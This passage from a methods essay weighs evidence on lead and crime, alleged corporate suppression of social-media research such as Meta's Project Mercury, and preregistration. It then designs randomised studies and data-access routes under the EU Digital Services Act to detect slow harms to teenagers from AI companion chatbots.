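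Talayero's team concluded that exposure to lead before birth or in childhood increases the risk of criminal behaviour, but that the effects on individuals are much smaller than comparisons of places suggest. The team based the first conclusion partly on a count of significant associations, which is risky when researchers test many outcomes and can choose which to emphasise. The team could not draw a useful funnel plot to check for publication bias because it lacked comparable estimates.

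In *Lead exposure and antisocial behavior*, Shaffer, Carlson and colleagues (2025) screened more than 15,000 studies and reviewed 43 of humans and 37 of animals. They also found the human outcomes too varied to pool. They rated the evidence as moderate for antisocial disorders and violations of social norms in humans and for changes in social behaviour in animals, but slight for aggression in both. Overall, they judged a causal link between lead and antisocial behaviour likely.

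Researchers can give lead to randomly chosen rats, which they can't do with children, so poverty can't explain the result. These experiments strengthen the case that lead can alter social behaviour, but they are weak evidence of how often that change leads a person to commit a crime, and they don't show how much crime fell when petrol became unleaded.

The different conclusions are therefore compatible. Shaffer and colleagues were judging whether lead causes antisocial behaviour, which a city needs to know when deciding whether to replace its lead pipes. Higney and colleagues were estimating how much of a particular fall in crime lead explains, which would matter to a historian of the 1990s. Suppose lead raised the share of teenagers with serious conduct problems from 5.0% to 5.5%, and homicide rose in proportion. Lead would be a real cause of harm and well worth removing, but removing it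 would cut homicide by only 9%, about a sixth of the 54% fall.

### Project Mercury

Unlike academics, who have an incentive to publish striking results, a company has an incentive to withhold results that make its product look harmful. Suppose a chatbot makes users 0.10 SD lonelier and its maker runs many small trials, each with a standard error of 0.10 SD. In about one trial in six, the chatbot will, by chance, appear to reduce loneliness. If the company publishes only those trials, their average result will be a reduction in loneliness of about 0.05 SD.

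The best-known allegation of this kind concerns a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a filing by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. According to the filing, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook, and those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

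The filing alleges that Meta then ended the research and told staff that negative media coverage had tainted the findings. An unnamed Meta researcher allegedly wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another allegedly worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The filing also alleges that Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

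Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotes. In a fuller reply quoted by LegalReader, Stone called the study a pilot meant to overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better after leaving Facebook because they expect to. He said Meta did not continue because the pilot failed to do this. When the filing appeared, the underlying documents were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

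Expectation effects are a serious problem, but they justify publishing a study with a clear warning or running a better one, not keeping it private. Allcott and colleagues ran a better one with Meta in the same year and also found that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state. Their finding makes Project Mercury's reported result more believable, and also shows that Meta allowed some unfavourable findings to be published.

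The filing gives outsiders too little information to judge the size of the effect in Project Mercury or the quality of the study. Lawyers choose documents that help their clients, so evidence from a lawsuit is biased in the opposite direction from a company's press releases. The problem is worse when companies publish little of their own research. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because people would misinterpret and misrepresent it. If Meta follows that advice, outsiders will learn about its research mainly from leaks and lawsuits.

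A company can also try to influence how other researchers read the evidence. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, unredacted court documents show that Meta set an internal goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, while resisting its own staff's proposals to study teenagers' health. This is a good reason to ask who funded a critic or a review, though it has no bearing on whether Haidt is right.

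### Ferguson's meta-analysis of social media experiments

The published experiments on social media can also be read in conflicting ways. In 2024, Ferguson pooled 27 of them and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations in the direction of harm, which was not significantly different from zero. Ferguson concluded that the experiments don't show that social media damages mental health.

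Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that the analysis combined very short breaks from social media with breaks of a week or more. A short break could make people feel worse even if a longer one would help, much as locked phone pouches lowered students' well-being only at first. They argued that the longer experiments tended to find benefits. If ten short trials found that a break lowered well-being by 0.10 SD and ten long ones found that it raised well-being by 0.20 SD, the average would be a benefit of 0.05 SD, which would hide both the harm from short breaks and the larger benefit from long ones.

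The objection is reasonable, but anyone who divides studies into groups after seeing their results can usually find a grouping that gives the answer they want. The split by length would be more convincing if new trials designed to compare short breaks with long ones found the same pattern.

Ferguson's result is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Because the estimate of 0.09 SD isn't significant, its 95% interval includes zero and must therefore reach at least 0.18 SD. The estimate itself is larger than the 0.060 SD that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook. So the pooled experiments are compatible both with no effect and with an effect large enough to matter across a population.

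### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, main outcomes and planned analysis before seeing the data. Readers can then see whether the researchers changed their plan. Shaffer, Forsyth and colleagues planned to pool the human studies in *Lead exposure and antisocial behavior* (2022). The finished review didn't pool them, and because the plan was public, readers can check the explanation for the change. Zhao and colleagues registered their predictions, which makes it less likely that they tested many outcomes and picked the one that worked.

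For company research, preregistration helps only if it covers every study. A company that registers a trial after a promising private pilot has already selected for a favourable result. A public plan for Project Mercury could have stated in advance how Meta would recognise expectation effects, for example by asking participants whether they expected to feel better and checking whether only those participants improved. Readers could then have judged whether expectation effects explained the pilot's result or Meta merely disliked it.

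A registered report goes further, because referees review the plan before the study begins and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan. This keeps the journal from favoring striking findings and removes the researchers' temptation to abandon dull ones. It would also constrain a company, but only if a contract prevented the company from withdrawing the data after seeing the results. Reviewing the plan can take months, and by then the company may have replaced the chatbot.

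Neither approach works well for old data that researchers have already seen, such as years of usage logs. For such data, researchers can report every reasonable analysis instead of one. Eight ways to measure chatbot use, five outcomes, four sets of adjustments and three follow-up periods make 480 possible analyses. If chatbots had no effect and there were no confounding, about 24 would be significant at the usual 5% level, and about 12 of those would suggest harm. A critic of the company could publish one of those 12, and the company could publish one of the others. If the company reported all 480, readers could see that both results had been selected. It could do this without releasing anyone's conversations, although outsiders would still have to trust that the list was complete.

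Higney and colleagues similarly ran more than a million versions of their analysis. Estimates from the 524,288 versions that used all the studies had two peaks, one near zero and one near 0.2, so their average of 0.16 hides a disagreement about which adjustments to make. Running more versions can't resolve that disagreement, because they may all share a flaw. If a company never recorded how lonely people were before they started using its chatbot, all 480 analyses could suggest harm only because lonely people use chatbots more.

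## Designing a study that could detect a slow harm from AI

Most research on chatbots and social media began after people were already using the product. Researchers who start before a launch can record how lonely people are beforehand and decide at random who gets the product first.

Suppose an AI company plans to add a companion feature to its assistant for users aged 13 to 17. The feature gives the assistant a personality, stores what a teenager tells it and sends a message if they haven't written for a day. A study could test whether offering the feature reduces the time teenagers spend with friends, and makes them lonelier, over three years.

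The study measures the effect of offering the feature because a company or a regulator can decide whether it is available, but not how much anyone uses it. Teenagers who ignore the feature still count in the offered group, which dilutes the effect, so the study has to be large enough to detect a smaller difference.

### Withholding the feature from some users

The company could keep the feature off for a random 5% of eligible users for three years. Facebook kept a holdout group for even longer, showing no ads to a random 0.5% of its users for nine years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 users with and without ads for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024) and found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook.

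If two million teenagers are eligible, the holdout group contains 100,000. Even if only one in ten people in each group answered a survey three years later, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.03 SD. But the people who answer in one group have to be comparable to those who answer in the other. Teenagers without the feature may switch to other apps, and a company that surveys only its active users would then lose more of the holdout group. Researchers should collect contact details at the start so they can also survey people who have deleted the app.

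Interference is the main scientific weakness, because most of the holdout group's friends will have the feature. Researchers can measure its effect by randomising twice, first what share of pupils in each school will get the feature, then which pupils. The table shows invented results, measured as the rise in loneliness relative to schools where nobody has the feature.

| Share of pupils offered the feature | Pupils offered it | Pupils not offered it |
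|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| Half | 0.07 SD | 0.03 SD |
| All | 0.10 SD | – |

In the schools where half the pupils get the feature, the gap between those with and without it is 0.04 SD, which is also what an ordinary holdout would measure. Giving the feature to everyone has an effect of 0.10 SD, so the holdout would miss more than half of the harm.

In a holdout study, most of the children get the untested feature, which is harder to defend than withholding it. Parents would need to give explicit consent, since few read the terms of service. An independent committee should also review the results every few months, and the study should set in advance how much harm would end the trial. Teenagers in the holdout group may still use a rival's companion app, which would make the two groups more alike and any effect look smaller. The company controls access to the feature, so without a contract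 it could end the holdout as soon as the results looked bad.

### Releasing the feature school by school

Facebook reached American colleges gradually, in an order its founders chose. An AI company could instead release a feature to schools in random order. Comparing schools that have the feature with schools still waiting for it would measure the effect of making it available to a whole school, including the effect on pupils who never open it.

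This deals with interference within schools, where teenagers make many of their friends. Pupils also have cousins and teammates at other schools, and harm that spreads through them to schools still waiting for the feature would make the estimate too low. Releasing the feature by region would keep more of these relationships within the same group, but the study would have far fewer groups to compare.

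The release has to be slow. If a third of schools got the feature in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, then by 2030 the study could compare three years of access only with two years or one. The study can compare three years with none only if some schools wait the full three years.

A gradual release can also mislead researchers who use schools that already have the feature as a comparison group. Suppose the feature makes pupils lonelier by 0.05 SD every year. School A gets it at the start of 2027 and school B at the start of 2029. During 2029, loneliness rises by 0.05 SD at both schools, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero. Standard regressions on staggered launches include comparisons like this one in their average. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing each school only with schools still waiting for the feature, which is another reason to keep some waiting until the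 end.

The company also has to know which school each user attends. Facebook could check college email addresses, and many schools now give pupils accounts, but a pupil can easily sign up with a personal address, so some pupils in waiting schools will get the feature early. Head teachers and parents may also object to their school's place in the queue, whether they want the feature sooner or not at all.

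### How many schools

Pupils at the same school resemble one another. They live in the same area and share teachers, and a bullying problem can make a whole year group lonelier. Each extra pupil from a school therefore adds less information than a pupil from a new one. If a study has m pupils per school and a within-school correlation of ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

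1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 500 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.02 between pupils in the same school, randomising schools instead of individuals multiplies the required sample by 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would take about 6,270 people per group if researchers randomised individuals, but about 69,000 pupils per group, or 138 schools, if they randomised schools. With two groups, the study would need 276 schools and 138,000 pupils.

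Surveying more pupils at each school hardly helps. With 100 pupils per school, the study needs 187 schools per group, and even with unlimited pupils per school it would need 126. The number of schools needed depends much more on the correlation. If the correlation is 0.04 instead of 0.02, the study needs 263 schools per group, so researchers should estimate the correlation from existing school surveys before they start recruiting.

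Measuring loneliness before the launch is the most effective way to save money. If schools' average loneliness at the start correlates at 0.8 with their average three years later, adjusting for the starting level removes 64% of the variation between schools. The study then needs only about 58 schools per group.

However, if only 30% of pupils use the feature and those pupils become 0.1 SD lonelier, the average effect across all pupils is 0.03 SD. The study then needs 383 schools per group without that adjustment and about 160 with it. No single research team has the staff to run a trial that large. A national survey that already visits hundreds of schools could add the questions cheaply, but the company would still have to agree to randomise the release.

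### Encouraging teenagers to use it or avoid it

Researchers can also run a trial when a feature is already available to everyone. They randomly choose some families to receive encouragement, such as a free subscription or a payment for staying off the feature, and offer the rest nothing. Every family can still choose whether to use the feature.

Dividing the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in their use of the feature, as in the instrumental-variable studies of lead, gives the effect on teenagers whose use changed because of the encouragement. This estimate doesn't cover teenagers who would have used the feature anyway, who may be the most attached to it.

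Suppose 40% of teenagers would normally use the feature regularly, encouragement to avoid it lowers that to 25%, and using it makes a teenager 0.2 SD lonelier. The difference between the groups is

0.15 × 0.2 SD = 0.03 SD

and the trial needs about 17,400 people per group. If stronger encouragement doubled the change in use to 30 percentage points, about 4,360 would be enough. Encouragement usually wears off, though, and a letter to parents is unlikely to have much influence on a teenager three years later. Australia's experience with its ban shows how little a study can reveal when few people change what they do.

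The encouragement must also have no effect on loneliness except through use of the feature. A letter warning that chatbots might make children lonely could prompt parents to invite their child's friends round. If those visits alone reduced loneliness by 0.01 SD, dividing by 0.15 would add 0.07 SD to the estimated harm. Researchers could send the other group a letter about friendship that doesn't mention chatbots, so that both groups get the same prompt.

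Researchers would struggle to justify encouraging children to use a product that might harm them. Encouraging children to avoid it is much easier to defend, but removing a product may not reverse the harm it has already done, as the experiment with X's feed suggested. The best participants are therefore children who haven't started using it. Researchers could pay randomly chosen families to wait until their child turns 16. To deal with interference, they could make the offer to whole year groups, so that friends wait together.

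Of these designs, I would choose the one that randomises the release by school and makes some schools wait three years, because it comes closest to measuring what happens when everyone has the feature.

### Predicting the third year from the first

By the end of a three-year trial, millions of teenagers outside it may have used the feature. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the surrogate index, which estimates long-term effects sooner by combining several early outcomes into a prediction of the long-term outcome.

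In this case, researchers would first need an older cohort study that followed teenagers for three years. They would use it to work out how well loneliness and time with friends after one year predict loneliness after three. Then they would apply the same formula to the first-year results of the trial and compare the groups. Suppose the formula, with everything in standard deviations, is

predicted loneliness = 0.5 × early loneliness − 0.2 × early time with friends

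If the feature raises loneliness by 0.04 SD in the first year and reduces time with friends by 0.10 SD, the predicted effect after three years is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 SD.

Athey and her co-authors tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Using only employment data from the first year and a half, they could have predicted the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for all nine years of data.

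The key assumption is that the early outcomes capture every route by which the treatment affects the later one. Two teenagers with the same early results must have the same expected loneliness after three years, whether or not they had the feature. This is plausible for job training, since people who find work early tend to stay in work, but much less plausible for chatbots. A 13-year-old who takes every quarrel to a chatbot may never learn to resolve one, but still have as many friends a year later. The harm might appear only at 16, when those friends move to different schools and the teenager has to make new ones.

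The index could even get the sign of the effect wrong. In the short trials, talking to a companion chatbot made people somewhat less lonely. If the feature lowered early loneliness by 0.10 SD and also lowered time with friends by 0.10 SD, the formula would predict a fall in loneliness of 0.03 SD after three years. But the older cohort felt less lonely mostly because they had good friends, while these teenagers feel less lonely because a chatbot answers them, so the same early loneliness score no longer predicts the same loneliness three years later.

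Researchers also have to assume that the older data still apply. Teenagers who saw little of their friends in 2015 had no companion chatbot to turn to, and both chatbots and teenagers will keep changing. Confounding is another problem. If depression caused both less time with friends and later loneliness, the formula will exaggerate how much loneliness results when a chatbot reduces time with friends.

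Researchers can partly check a surrogate index within the trial by using results from the first six months to predict the second year, then comparing the prediction with the actual results. The index is a reasonable early warning if it suggests harm, but a company shouldn't end a trial early because the index looks reassuring.

### What has to exist before the launch

A baseline survey is the most urgent requirement, because nobody can carry one out after people have started using AI. The number of children who have never used a chatbot is already shrinking. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state and found that more than half were using chatbots, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026).

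Besides measuring loneliness and time with friends, the survey should ask pupils to name their friends. Researchers could then see whether a pupil became lonelier when friends started using the feature. The survey should also record five aspects of AI use that Parikh and colleagues list: whether pupils have access, which tools they use, how intensively they use them, for what purpose, and how much they depend on them.

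Keeping participants is harder than recruiting them. In the six-month feed trial by Stray and colleagues, survey responses fell from 16,823 to 3,739. A three-year study that lost people at that rate would be almost useless. Pupils who answer surveys in class are much easier to keep, although researchers would have to follow those who change schools or leave at 16.

Surveys don't show how teenagers used the feature, so the study also needs usage logs, with consent from both parents and children. One company's logs don't cover rival apps, but a phone app that records time spent on each service could. The company should also keep a dated record of every change to the model, its instructions, its memory and the messages it sends unprompted. Ideally, it would keep old versions running so researchers could run the same test conversations on each. Otherwise, if loneliness jumped in the second year,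 nobody could tell whether the harm had built up slowly or a new version had made the chatbot harder to stop using.

The Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning organisation that also advised the family in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, says outsiders could get such records if companies opened their data or users donated their own conversations. Company data cover all users, but today's partnerships are one-off, and researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results. Researchers can collect donated data without the company's permission, but people willing to share their conversations may not be typical users.

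The organisation cites the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System as a model. Hospitals and insurers keep their confidential health records, and researchers send them questions and receive only the answers. Similarly, researchers could ask an AI company for the average loneliness score of pupils who used the feature for over an hour a day, without seeing any conversations. But someone independent would still have to check that the company had included all its records.

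### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

European law already gives some researchers a right to company data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), "vetted" researchers can request internal data from these companies to study "systemic risks", which include negative effects on minors and on users' mental well-being. The European Commission (2025) explains that vetted researchers must belong to a research institution and promise to publish their results free of charge. Article 40(12) lets a wider group of researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, use publicly accessible data.

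The European Commission has classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and given it until January 2027 to comply with the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, 31 August 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. They say it is unclear how far the rules cover ordinary chat, which doesn't necessarily search the web, but they think chat could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Whether the rules cover chat is crucial for a study of loneliness, because chat is the function teenagers confide in.

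The process is slow. Researchers apply to a national regulator through an online portal, and the regulator of the country where the company has its European base decides. For many of the largest platforms, that is Coimisiún na Meán in Ireland. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe requesting TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven conditions. The researchers worked full time at two universities but hadn't proved their status, partly because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. They also hadn't justified the data and time periods they wanted. They conclude that researchers should treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

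Regulators had received 49 applications for vetted researchers' access to data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported the next day, in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that nobody had yet obtained access. By September, the organisation AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

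Even when it works well, Article 40 will provide only some of the data this study needs. It gives researchers access to data a company holds, but doesn't require the company to create a holdout group or ask its users whether they are lonely. It also doesn't apply to a companion app with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, even if those users are strongly attached to it. Article 40 would be most useful for obtaining logs and the results of tests the company has already run.

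### What the AI Psychological Research Coalition proposes

Psychologists and campaigners have started to organise this kind of research. The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference in Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026. Prinstein helped found the coalition, along with the psychologist Zak Stein and groups including the Center for Humane Technology.

SmarterArticles, summarising the Coalition's press release, reports that participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research: mental illness, cognitive functioning, social functioning, processes within a person such as identity and emotion regulation, overreliance, AI's effect on information and knowledge, and human development. The Coalition plans shared research infrastructure, a literature review that it will keep updating, and coordinated funding. Policy, legal and public health groups also agreed to work with psychologists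 on safety testing.

The companion-feature study fits at least three of these areas, and it most needs shared infrastructure. Several universities could use the same loneliness questionnaire, recruit schools together and negotiate with companies as a group. But the seven areas don't specify study designs. One trial with a few hundred schools would be more valuable than separate projects on all seven, which could easily produce dozens of small surveys that can't distinguish harm from reverse causation.

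The Coalition's ties to campaigners also create a risk of bias. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group and one of the Coalition's partners, announced its launch in February under the name AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. The Coalition invited adults to send in their stories if they had noticed significant changes in behaviour, mood or relationships after prolonged use of AI. Such stories have the same limits as other case reports. According to SmarterArticles, the Coalition's literature review describes itself as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Preregistration would help the Coalition as much as it would help a company, because both have a preferred answer.

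### Combining designs with different biases

Even a very good trial of the companion feature would have weaknesses, so it helps to triangulate, which means answering the same question with several designs whose biases differ, preferably in opposite directions.

| Design | Likely problem | Effect on the estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout of individual users | Friends of the holdout group have the feature | Too low if the harm spreads between friends |
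| Staggered release by school | Pupils at waiting schools use rival apps | Too low |
| Encouragement to avoid the feature | Parents also arrange more time with friends | Too high |
| Cohort study that imitates a trial | Lonely teenagers seek out the feature | Too high |

Suppose the school trial finds that the feature makes its users 0.06 SD lonelier and the cohort study finds 0.12 SD. If the biases in the table are the main ones, the true effect probably lies between the two. If the cohort study finds harm but a large, precise school trial finds none, the likely explanation is reverse causation. Researchers should write down the expected direction of each bias before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to invent a bias that explains away an unwelcome estimate.

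Combining studies doesn't help if they share a flaw. All four designs could rely on what teenagers say about their own loneliness. If talking about feelings with a chatbot made teenagers more willing to admit to being lonely, every study would appear to show harm even if nobody had become lonelier. The programme therefore needs at least one outcome that doesn't depend on self-reports, such as how many classmates name a pupil as a friend.

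The natural experiments on lead had this kind of variety, but they took decades to assemble, and American regulators had acted long before.

### Acting before the proof arrives

The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered the first cuts in petrol lead in 1973. Nevin's first paper on lead and crime appeared in 2000, four years after the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles. Regulators acted because they knew that lead was poisonous and that it ruined catalytic converters, which new cars needed to reduce other pollution. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the cuts, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof that lead from exhaust had already harmed people. If the agency had waited for good evidence on crime, another generation of children would have breathed the lead.

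How much evidence regulators need depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the companion feature is harmful, h the loss from allowing it if it is, and c the loss from withholding it if it isn't. Withholding it is better if

p > c ÷ (c + h)

If the harm would be four times as large as the lost benefit, the threshold is 20%. Leaded petrol had a low threshold because refiners could make petrol without lead at modest cost. Companion chatbots might have a higher one, since some isolated teenagers may get comfort from them. The threshold is also lower for slow harms, because by the time researchers detect one, many children will have had years of exposure that nobody can undo.

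In written testimony to the US Senate, Prinstein (2025) argued that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act". That is right for measures that are easy to adopt and reverse, such as stopping a chatbot from sending teenagers unprompted messages. It is less convincing for a permanent ban on all companion features, which would do more harm if it proved mistaken. A three-year delay for younger teenagers falls between the two.

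Regulators can also introduce rules in a way that produces evidence. A government could restrict companion chatbots in randomly chosen regions first and extend the rule to the others two years later, rather than restricting them everywhere on the same day, as Australia did with social media. Some parents would object that their children had to wait for protection, and others that their children were restricted first. But governments often introduce policies in stages anyway because they lack the staff to do everything at once, and choosing the order at random would cost almost nothing.
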